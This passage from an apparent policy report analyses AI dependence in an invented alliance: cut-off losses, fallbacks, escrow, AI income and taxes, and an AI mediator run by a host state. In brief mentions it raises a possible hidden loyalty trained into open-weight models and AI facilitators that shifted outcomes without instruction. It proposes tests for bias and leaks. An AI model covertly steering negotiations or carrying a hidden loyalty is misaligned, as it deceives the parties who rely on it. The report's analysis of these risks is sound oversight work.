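Suppose the shared system in the invented alliance handles 60% of state D's electricity dispatch. D's own staff and older software could take over 25 percentage points of this, leaving 35% of all dispatch uncovered. Suppose also that D's economy loses $20m a day for every 10 percentage points uncovered, and that a full replacement takes 120 days. The table compares this case with an 18-day cut-off (the length of the Fable 5 suspension) and with a better fallback.

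| D's fallback (invented figures) | Uncovered | Loss per day | Loss over 18 days | Loss over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 35 points | $70m | $1.26bn | $8.4bn |
| 50 points | 10 points | $20m | $0.36bn | $2.4bn |

The better fallback saves D $6bn in a 120-day cut-off. If such a cut-off has a 5% chance of happening in any year, the saving is worth $300m a year on average, and D should be willing to pay up to that amount each year for the extra 25 points. At a 1% chance, the saving is worth $60m a year. Shorter cut-offs also reduce it, so a 5% chance of an 18-day cut-off makes the fallback worth only $45m a year. Nobody has good data for these probabilities, so D's officials should work with a range and distrust any single estimate.

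The average understates A's leverage, because A can profit from a threat without carrying it out. If the threat is credible, D's government might give up something worth almost $8.4bn to avoid the loss. With the better fallback, it would refuse any demand worth more than $2.4bn. A would then have less reason to make the threat, so the fallback may also reduce the chance of a cut-off. D would suffer the same loss if it used a legal right to leave the alliance without having a replacement.

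Replacing the system faster can reduce the loss as much as adding to the fallback. If D could replace the system in 60 days, the original loss would fall from $8.4bn to $4.2bn, the same reduction as D would get from another 17.5 points of fallback.

The formula is crude and can overstate or understate the loss. It counts the whole uncovered share as lost until the last day, but if D restored service steadily over the 120 days, it would lose about half as much. The formula can also understate the harm from a severe shortage, because it assigns the same cost to every percentage point. Engineers would first disconnect the factories that can best bear it, but beyond some level of shortage they would have to disconnect hospitals and water pumps or risk the whole grid failing. D should therefore estimate deaths separately from the dollar figure. It should also consider what would happen if A cut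 off several members at once, because they would all need the same spare equipment and would have less electricity to sell one another.

### Ways to reduce dependence

The simplest fallback is a staff of trained operators, but they need equipment that works without the alliance. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it through disruption, without any AI gaining control. They divide the work of control into sensing, decision-making and intervention. D's engineers might keep the authority to open every circuit breaker but be unable to use it effectively if only the alliance's software collects the readings they need to decide which one to open. D therefore needs its own meters and control software. If the extra 25 points required 1,000 more operators at $100,000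 a year each (both figures invented), wages would come to $100m, well below the $300m limit. To keep their skills, the operators would have to run part of the grid regularly, and on those days D would lose whatever efficiency the AI provides.

A second supplier can take over faster than new staff could if it is already connected. D could give it a tenth of the work all year, which would avoid the refitting that Ukraine's drones needed but would mean paying for two systems. The supplier should also answer to a different government. This is difficult when most advanced models come from two countries, and under pressure like that in the State Department's draft letter, D might lose its place in the alliance for using a supplier from the other camp.

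Open-weight models avoid some of this trouble, since no one can withdraw a model that D has already downloaded. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, countries outside the United States must now choose between American models that they might lose at any time and domestic and open models, largely from China, that are a step behind and carry additional risks. An index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives an idea of the lag. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, while Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the strongest open-weight model in its comparison, at 46.3, SiliconANGLE reported that month.

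For electricity dispatch this lag may not matter much, because a fallback only has to keep the grid stable. It matters more in cyber defence, where the attacker may be using the best model available. Security is at least as important as the lag. Attackers can download the same weights and search them for weaknesses, and if someone finds a flaw, D has to fix its own copy. The developer may also have trained a hidden loyalty into the model. D also needs enough chips to run the model, so it should buy them before a crisis and check whether their supplier's government could block replacements.

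Escrow would give the members access to the alliance's own model. A third party outside A would keep a copy of the weights, along with the software and settings needed to run them, and would release it if A cut a member off. Companies have long made similar arrangements for the source code of software they depend on. To guard against theft, the members could encrypt the copy and divide the key among the nine states other than A, so that unlocking the copy would require any six of them but not A's consent.

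Escrow has serious difficulties. A copy in escrow is one more copy for spies to steal, which gives A and its companies a defensible reason to refuse. A could also comply at first, then stop depositing new versions some months before a cut-off. A's export controls might forbid the deposit. Escrow also requires D or its partners to have data centres ready.

Smaller countries could share those data centres. *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times by the investor Anirudh Suri, proposes that middle powers such as India, France and Japan set up a "Common Compute Reserve", like a strategic oil reserve. He hopes they could together credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models, and require companies to share model weights in return for access to their markets. But he admits that each country would be tempted to make its own deal with a superpower, as happened over tariffs.

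Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI; China had 15% and everyone else about 10%. This is a strong argument against trying to train rival frontier models, but a weaker one against a reserve that only runs existing models for essential services during a cut-off, because running models takes far less computing power than training them. Members would still have to spread the reserve over several countries to avoid depending on a new host. They would also need to decide in advance who gets served first, since a reserve large enough for two states that are cut off might be too small for nine.

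### A cut-off drill

D cannot know that its fallback covers 25 points until it has tested the fallback. In a cut-off drill, the grid operator blocks its own access to the alliance's system and runs the service without it. The drills could start with one region on a mild night and work up to a large part of the country on a winter working day. Later drills should last several days, because exhausted staff and outdated forecasts cause few problems during the first shift. Engineers should be able to reconnect within minutes if customers are about to lose power. Until then the connection has to stay fully closed, because an open connection can hide dependencies, such as fallback software that checks its users' passwords on a server in A.

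The regulator should write down the pass mark beforehand. It might require the fallback to take over 25 points within two hours and hold them for three days without cutting off any customer. Its inspectors would record how much load the fallback carried, how long the handover took and which other services failed unexpectedly.

A drill can fail even if the lights stay on. The operators may keep telephoning A's support desk, or the only engineer who understands the old software may have retired. Or the fallback may carry 25 points at night but only 15 on a weekday morning, which leaves D with 45 uncovered points instead of 35. A 120-day cut-off would then cost D $10.8bn, $2.4bn more than its government believed. If ministers cancel a drill because it seems too dangerous, D should count only the points that its fallback carried in the last drill it completed.

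D also needs to practise for a service that gets worse but keeps running. SpaceX first told Ukrainian officers that the October failure was a technical error, and pilots later found that the speed at which they lost contact varied from day to day. In a simulator, D's regulator could secretly make the dispatch system's recommendations slightly worse and measure how long the engineers took to notice.

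A should not receive the detailed results, which would show it where D is weakest. But if the drill goes well, D may want to announce that it did, because A is less likely to threaten a country it knows can manage without the service.

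## Working out who gains the income

Using an AI service moves money between countries, even if nobody ever cuts the service off. When employers in state D of the invented alliance replace staff with the alliance's AI, they pay companies in A instead of workers in D. An official can follow this money by asking who gets paid, who loses wages, who can tax the gains and who can raise the price later. Where the income goes affects power as well as wealth, because it pays for the next chips and models, and because governments tend to look after whoever funds them.

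### Who is paid for the AI

Anthropic's accounts give the best view of this income, because the company had to disclose them to sell shares. Its revenue was $41m in 2023, $386m in 2024, $4.59bn in 2025 and $16.29bn in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96bn, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). US rules require an audit of the full-year accounts in such a filing but not of the quarterly ones, so the 2026 figures are probably unaudited.

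OpenAI is still private and its figures are less certain. A Reuters source put its annualised revenue at $50bn in October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but Axios had reported nearly $70bn in September. Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed people. By either figure, two American companies now sell AI at a combined rate of more than $100bn a year. These sales figures don't show market shares, which are hard to work out because companies such as Google and Microsoft bundle AI with other products.

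Much of this money goes to the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, though some agreements are conditional and it may end up paying less. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists commitments of at least $110bn to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5bn to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. Amazon and Google also each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100bn, so they gain both as suppliers and as shareholders. Anthropic itself is so far not earning the monopoly profits that critics fear. It made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter, after a profit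 of $974m in the second.

Investment is also concentrated. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3bn, the most on record, and six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and TSMC, put in another $26bn privately. Foreigners can buy the shares but get very little control. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters, although they own only about 10% of the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing with the US regulator. A separate trust elects most of the board.

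More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Anthropic's five biggest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

### Who loses wages and who can tax the gains

Suppose employers in D spend $10bn a year on work that AI could do, and A's companies offer to do it for $4bn. D taxes wages at 30% and company profits at 20%. The displaced workers find no other jobs, and the employers keep what they save. Some years later, A's companies raise the price to $7bn.

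| Yearly amounts before tax (invented) | Before AI | AI at $4bn | AI at $7bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's workers | $10bn | 0 | 0 |
| Extra profit of D's employers | 0 | $6bn | $3bn |
| A's AI companies | 0 | $4bn | $7bn |
| D's tax revenue from the above | $3bn | $1.2bn | $0.6bn |

At the first price, D's treasury loses $1.8bn a year just as it has more unemployed people to support. D as a whole loses $4bn, but it would gain overall if the displaced workers found new jobs paying more than $4bn in total. Competition might also force the employers to pass some of their savings on to customers.

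Nobody knows how many workers would find such jobs. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, predicts that income will shift from workers to owners of capital by default. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that it could do all human occupations by 2116. Those two achievements are almost the same, so the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust both dates.

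Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what governments could tax if the displacement is large. They consider this likely enough to prepare for but not certain. They show that as the owners of capital receive a larger share of income, the most a government can raise by taxing wages shrinks towards zero as a share of output. Governments would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. This could include a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure AI use, as long as only final consumers paid it, not businesses. Such taxes suit a country like D, which can tax what its residents buy even if the seller's profits are in A.

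A consumption tax raises little if residents have no income to spend, or if AI systems use most of what the economy produces. For the second case, Korinek and Lockwood propose an annual tax on AI capital, at about 4% in their simplest model. But most of that capital would be in A's data centres, which D has no authority to tax. A could keep funding itself from AI after D's tax base had shrunk.

### Who can set the price

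A's companies can charge D's employers up to the next-best supplier's price plus the cost of switching. In the example, they could keep charging $7bn if a rival charged $5bn and switching cost the equivalent of $2bn a year. As D's fallback weakens, switching costs more and a cut-off does more harm, so a supplier that can threaten a cut-off can usually also charge more.

Today's market shows little sign of this. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that further cuts were possible. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, but that measures how fast they are adopting AI, not whether they could leave. Prices should stay under pressure as long as rivals remain close to the leader.

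### How a small lead can grow

Under ordinary exponential growth, a proportional lead does not widen by itself. If country A's economy is twice the size of country B's and both grow by 5% a year, A's will still be twice as large in a century. The ratio changes only if the growth rates differ. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 1.5%, the first will be almost three times as large after 70 years.

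*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that one economy's lead over another could widen even if both follow the same growth path. Today, more machines need more workers, which limits growth. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, including building more robots and chips, a larger economy could also grow at a faster rate. In the paper's toy example, the leader is one step ahead on a very steep curve. Its output is about 20 times the follower's at one point and about 150 times one step later.

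A gentler formula makes the mechanism easier to follow:

Y(t) = 1 / (1/Y₀ − 0.05t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, and Y(t) is its output after t years. The yearly growth rate at any moment is 5% times the output, so A, which starts at 2, initially grows at 10% a year, and B, which starts at 1, at 5%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2:1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3:1 |
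| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6:1 |

By year eight, A is growing at 50% a year and B at about 8%. The formula gives A infinite output in year ten, so it must stop being accurate before then. It assumes that the two economies do not trade, that B cannot copy A's technology, and that neither runs short of energy, land or materials.

The size of the original lead matters more than the table suggests. B follows A's path with a constant ten-year delay. If the delay were only three months, A would start out 2.5% larger than B and would be 12.5% larger after eight years. A would not be twice B's size until three months before the formula breaks down, when A's output would be 40 times its starting level.

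Cotra reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She warns that a delay of a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. That is right in principle, but as the three-month case shows, the acceleration would have to be extreme. Followers can also catch up in sales. Anthropic sold very little in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is now $68bn, about level with the higher estimate for OpenAI and well above the lower one. Still, Anthropic does not seem to consider its position safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

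All three companies are American, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI can draw on the same chip suppliers and many of the same investors. A state elsewhere would find it harder to catch up because it has far less computing power. Open-weight models let it copy part of the leader's technology after some delay. It can also grow faster by buying AI services from the leader, but the leader can restrict that trade.

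Physical limits are harder to judge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes them as remote, because humanity uses energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. To approach that limit, an economy has to build power stations and factories, each of which now takes about one to three years. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on copies, their number would double about every two and a half years. That is very fast, but rivals would still see it coming. It would also require robots that can replace nearly all manual workers, and today's are far too clumsy. The growth argument is therefore a poor basis for forecasting when A will dominate, though it does give members a good reason to track how far behind the leader they are.

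### Governments that need their citizens less

A government that depends on AI income might have less reason to look after its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, bases this claim on the history of states that depend on oil or minerals. Most governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. An oil state gets much less back from such spending. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that every government could end up in that position if machines did the work and AI companies paid the taxes. It recommends tracking where state revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

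Researchers had made similar arguments long before AI. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse: An Essay Series* on the forum LessWrong, the essayists quote Terry Karl, a political scientist who argued in 1997 that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions. They also quote Miguel Centeno's account of nineteenth-century Peru, where the government could sell guano, a fertiliser, and so never had to build an administration that could tax its people.

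But resource income does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. The essays cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much to spend on welfare by judging what threatens their hold on power. Norway did better than both and now has a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Countries that expect AI income should therefore strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

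In the LessWrong discussion, one critic doubts the whole analogy because countries like Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. This is a fair criticism of comparing Norway with Congo, but less so of comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in 1970 and later had similar incomes. Another critic thinks that coups, propaganda and lobbying would take power from people long before slow economic pressures did. The essayists reply that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter economically.

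Citizens of a democracy can also vote for a share of the gains, which the subjects of most oil states never could. This may be the best objection, at least while elections still work. 80,000 Hours fears that progress could outpace election cycles, and Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, doubts that democratic institutions would survive growth of 30% a year with double-digit unemployment. No economy has gone through anything similar, so both concerns are untested.

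No government today is close to funding itself from AI. The $68bn that Anthropic now earns in a year is less than 2% of the roughly $5tn that the US federal government collects. In an alliance, only the host country would resemble an oil state. The other members would lose wage taxes without gaining the AI companies' taxes. If A made up the difference, D's ministers would have to please A's government as well as their own voters.

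### Remedies and who could enforce them

Price rules are easiest to agree on before anyone depends on the service. The members could require A's companies to charge every member the same price and limit yearly increases. D's regulator could fine a company for breaking the rule, but the company could respond by leaving D, so the fine works only if the company wants to keep selling there. A's regulator has much more power over the company but less reason to use it. A limit based on costs would also need auditors, because a supplier in the same corporate group could overcharge the company for computing, which would raise the limit and move the profit to the supplier. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party to check. This would stop a company from keeping its best model to itself only if there were also a price rule, because otherwise the company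 could ask more than anyone would pay.

Shared ownership gives members part of the profit whatever the price. Korinek and Lockwood favour public investment funds, partly because such funds insure a country against uncertainty about how AI will develop. Buying in late is expensive. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, 1% of the company cost about $18bn. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so a fund that needed cash would have to sell shares. Company law protects shareholders, but the courts that apply it are in the host state, whose government could also freeze foreign holdings. Members would be safer if they jointly owned the alliance's operating company from the start and placed some of its assets outside A.

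A windfall clause is a promise to share profits above some very high level. Companies may agree because they do not expect to reach that level, or expect to be enormously rich if they do. Suppose one of A's companies promises 20% of its yearly profit above $50bn. If it makes $80bn, it owes $6bn. If it pays a sister company an extra $30bn for computing, its profit falls to $50bn and it owes nothing. The contract must therefore define profit for the whole group and name a beneficiary with the right to sue, preferably before arbitrators outside A. The promise offers little protection if the company can amend it. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of OpenAI, which had a structure meant to distribute profits above a limit to the world and then set about removing the limit. Anthropic will give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*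 (2026). A transfer of shares is harder to take back than a promise, although whoever runs the fund still decides who benefits.

Payments to non-members are the hardest to enforce, because the recipients have no vote in the alliance and little to withhold from it. *The Intelligence Curse* expresses doubt that even the United States would extend a basic income to foreigners. A treaty could make the payments a legal obligation, but only A could collect a levy from companies on its territory. Without A's cooperation, the other members could still collect a consumption tax on AI at home and pay part of the revenue into a common fund.

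The sums would be small at first. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise about $680m a year, less than a dollar for each of the more than 800 million people who live on under $3 a day. If AI income grew large enough for the payments to matter, the recipients would come to depend on them. A fixed formula would then protect recipients better than yearly decisions by the alliance's council. Paying people directly would also give their governments less opportunity to fund themselves with the money.

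## Checking what an AI mediator can do to the parties in a conflict

Members of an alliance will quarrel over prices and shared income, and sometimes over borders or water. The invented ten-state alliance offers an AI mediator for such disputes, which runs on A's computers. This may look harmless, because a mediator only helps the parties find a settlement they can both accept, whereas a judge or arbitrator imposes one. Suppose H and J dispute a river they share, and A's government wants H to do well. An agreement to divide the river's benefits is worth 100 to H and J together. Without an agreement, each would get 20.

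To find out what A could do, J's officials can go through the mediation step by step. The mediator gathers each side's position, talks to each in private, drafts a settlement and argues for it. Afterwards it may verify that both sides comply and help enforce the deal. Researchers have tested AI systems on the first four steps with volunteers, who discussed public policy, gifts to charity or a purchase that had gone wrong. The experiments involved no diplomats or armed groups and did not cover verification or enforcement, so the claims below about those two steps rest on reasoning alone.

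### Gathering positions and talking in private

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes how it works. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion. One language model turns the opinions into many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election to select the best statements. The members then privately rank those statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

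A negotiator should pay most attention to the second model, because it estimates what each person will accept. Whoever runs such a model for H and J could use it to estimate the least J would accept, without J knowing. If J admits in private that it would get only 20 without a deal, and A tells H, then H can offer 21 and refuse to go higher.

The mediator does need some of this information. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, ran 164 simulated disputes between a buyer and a seller over a basketball shirt, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the bad reviews and an apology. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. This appeared to help the parties find better deals where their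 priorities differed, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The sellers' messages also became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI spoke, which didn't happen with the human mediators. But 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator still ended without a deal, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Another AI always played the buyer, so the experiment is weak evidence about disputes between two angry humans, and even weaker evidence about disputes between two governments.

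A human mediator can also betray a confidence, but the AI mediator's operators would hold a searchable record of every dispute any member had brought, including what the member's negotiators conceded under pressure.

### Drafting a settlement

Whoever writes the draft decides which proposals the parties spend their time on. The evidence that AI can write such drafts well comes mainly from the Habermas Machine study, which had 5,734 participants, all in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators got some training and a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

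The groups that used the machine also ended up less divided. The gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal widened by about eight percentage points, while it didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The procedure may have contributed as much as the AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement in the rounds that the human mediators won. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, opinions shifted on several issues but not on Brexit, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use such a system in an entrenched conflict.

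Later work by Google DeepMind is more worrying. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to discuss how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In the larger of their two experiments, each group held one discussion without AI and two with an AI facilitator, which used a different strategy each time. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed, but they did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other.

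Nobody had told the facilitators to disfavour that charity. The transcripts suggest that they repeated and tidied up group members' unusual proposals, which made them look more official. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so others should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. J's delegates could likewise leave a mediation feeling heard even though the draft had moved several points towards H.

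An owner could steer a draft by changing the weight the system gives to each side. In the Habermas Machine's first drafts, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. A change of a few hundredths would not be visible in any single draft. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by the researcher Palomo Hernández that choosing training data, targets and ways of combining opinions always builds in some view of what a discussion is for.

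### Persuading the negotiators

A mediator also has to argue for its draft, and AI is good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their opinion on a British policy question from 0 to 100 before and after an AI or a human tried to change it. The AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, people who could give away part of a £1 bonus gave about 15p more to Save the Children after talking to the AI than after talking to professional fundraising canvassers.

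The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

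This does not show that an AI could talk J's negotiators out of their position. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, no instructions from a minister, and no staff to check what they were told. The AI also did not compete against negotiators. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators may be more persuasive than the people they tested, and that face-to-face talks may work differently.

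The results are more relevant to the people who have to approve a settlement. If J holds a referendum on the river treaty, its voters will resemble the participants much more closely than its diplomats do, and A's systems could talk to all of them. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. If both sides in a dispute rely on the same supplier, that supplier also gains influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

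Two simple rules would help. The parties can limit the length and speed of the mediator's messages, since this removed the AI's advantage in the experiment. They can also wait before signing. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A treaty lasts much longer than that, so J could still be bound by a deal after the arguments for it had stopped persuading people. That follow-up came too late to show how much of the effect wears off within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier studies that measured the effects of AI persuasion after one and two months, and J's officials should consult those before choosing a waiting period.

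### Verifying and enforcing the deal

After the signing, someone has to measure how much water each side takes. If A's system reads the gauges and satellite images, A can overlook H's violations or report J for small ones. The system can also decide what vague clauses mean. For example, if the agreement lets each side take "reasonable" extra water in a drought, the AI that wrote the phrase would decide what is reasonable, and J may have no independent data to dispute this.

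Enforcement gives A even more power. If the treaty allowed the alliance to reduce a violator's electricity supply, A would draft the rules, report violations and carry out the punishment. An appeal to a human would help only if it came before the penalty.

The case for a mediator with this much power is that strong states have long used threats and rewards to bring enemies to an agreement, and some agreements may hold only because a powerful outsider guarantees them. But the guarantor does not have to be the mediator, since H and J could choose a different state, or several, to hold the penalties.

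### Whether the mediator should be neutral

Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a biased mediator can be more credible than a neutral one. Wars can start because one side underestimates the other's willingness to fight. In Kydd's example, Argentina would presumably not have seized the Falkland Islands if it had known that Britain would fight for them. A mediator who knows that the other side will fight can prevent such a mistake, but only if the side that has to back down believes the warning.

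Suppose J is deciding whether to demand 70 of the river's 100 instead of 50. If H is weak, J will get 70. If H is determined, the talks will fail and J will get 20. J thinks there is a 30% chance that H is determined, so it expects 55 on average from the higher demand (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20) and will take the risk.

Now suppose a mediator that knows H's intentions tells J that H will not give way. A mediator that cares only about avoiding a breakdown would say this whether or not it was true, so J learns nothing and makes the demand anyway. A mediator that wants J to do well would give the warning only when it was true, so J can believe it and now expects 64 (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50), with no risk of a breakdown.

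An AI system rewarded in training for agreement, as the Habermas Machine was, resembles the mediator who only wants to avoid a breakdown. J should therefore be sceptical when it hears from such a system that H will never accept less. If A also favours H, J has a second reason for doubt, but H could believe A's mediator when it advised H to concede.

Bias can also make a mediator less effective. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) limits his earlier argument. He argues that where the problem is that two sides do not trust each other to cooperate, a mediator biased towards one of them will be ineffective, at least in a single encounter. In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective in general. He also warns that the historical record is hard to interpret because the mediators most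 likely to succeed tend not to take part.

The parties may also reject a biased mediator. In the formal model of *Biased Mediation*, they accept a mediator only if the bias is not too great, and a mediator they accept can be as effective as a neutral one. The model depends on the parties being free to refuse. If J fears losing its electricity if it rejects A's mediator, J's acceptance is no evidence that the bias is small.

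A mediator could also earn trust by having something to lose from lying. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that democracies make more credible mediators because their media are more likely to expose a deception. To expose a deception by an AI mediator, outsiders would need to be able to inspect its records. A good reputation would also belong to only one version of the system, which A could replace overnight.

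### How a threat outside the talks changes the deal

A can tilt the result without any bias in what the mediator says. The mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for how two equally skilled bargainers would divide a gain. Each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. If h and j are the amounts that H and J would have without a deal, then:

H's share = h + (100 − h − j) / 2 = 50 + (h − j) / 2

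If H and J would each have 20 without a deal, a deal worth 100 adds 60, and splitting that equally leaves each side with 50. If A can withdraw the electricity dispatch service from J when the talks fail, J's no-deal value falls to 0. The deal then adds 80, so H gets 20 + 40 = 60 and J gets 40. J's share of the deal falls by half the amount that A can remove from J's no-deal value.

| Situation (invented figures) | H without a deal | J without a deal | H's share | J's share |
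|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| A will certainly cut off J | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 25% chance that A cuts off J | 20 | 15 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| A will certainly cut off both | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A does not have to threaten a cut-off, as long as both sides know that one is possible and roughly agree on how likely it is. The mediator could treat H and J identically in every message, so an inspector who read only the transcripts would find nothing wrong.

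In the last row the split is fair again, but each side would now lose 50 by walking away, instead of 30. A could use this to rush both sides into an agreement whose terms and timing suited A.

The formula leaves out differences in negotiators' skill, their misjudgments of each other's alternatives, and their occasional refusal of a deal because it insults them. Many disputes are also about things that can't be finely divided. A side with a worse alternative usually has to accept a worse deal, but how much worse is harder to predict.

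### Tests for a mediation service

*The mediator should be separate from supply and enforcement.* J's officials should ask whether any one state or company could stop both the mediation and a service that J depends on. Companies already combine such roles. Campion (2025), in *The Multiverse of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Google developed the Habermas Machine while supplying cloud services to the Israeli government, and recommends that large technology companies separate their civilian and military work more clearly. An internal division would not be enough for J, because both halves would still answer to the same owner and government. A mediator with a different owner, under a different government, would be better.

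Full separation may be impossible because there are so few suppliers of advanced AI. A could then promise to keep all services running during the talks and, if they fail, for, say, a year afterward. The promise improves J's position only as far as H and J believe it. A fallback of J's own is more dependable. If that fallback raised J's no-deal value from 0 to 10, J's share would rise from 40 to 45.

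*Each side could bring its own AI.* Kydd's argument suggests that J will most readily believe advice from a system on its own side. That system could check the mediator's claims, look for hidden costs in a draft and keep up with the volume of text. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on behalf of each participant. J's adviser has to run outside A's control, or A would learn J's strategy from it. A richer state could also afford a better adviser, so the alliance might pay to ensure that every side's adviser meets a minimum standard.

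To keep the private talks from its owner, the mediator could run on computers that neither A nor the parties control, with encrypted records that the operator deletes after the case. J can test for leaks by rehearsing a made-up dispute, telling the mediator something in confidence and watching whether it turns up in H's offers or A's diplomacy. A leak would prove that the service is unsafe, but J would learn much less from finding none, since A might save what it knows for a dispute that matters.

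The parties should see what the operator tells the system to do, what its training rewarded, and when either one changes. Seeing the instructions is not enough, because the facilitators in the charity experiment shifted money without being told to. The parties should also run the same invented dispute many times, swapping the names of H and J in half of the runs. Suppose the share given to the side in the weaker position typically varies by about 10 points from run to run. With 200 runs for each naming, the difference between the two average shares would have a margin of error of about two points, so a difference of three points would be good evidence of bias. The test has to use the exact version that will handle the real case, and it could miss a bias that appears only in real cases.

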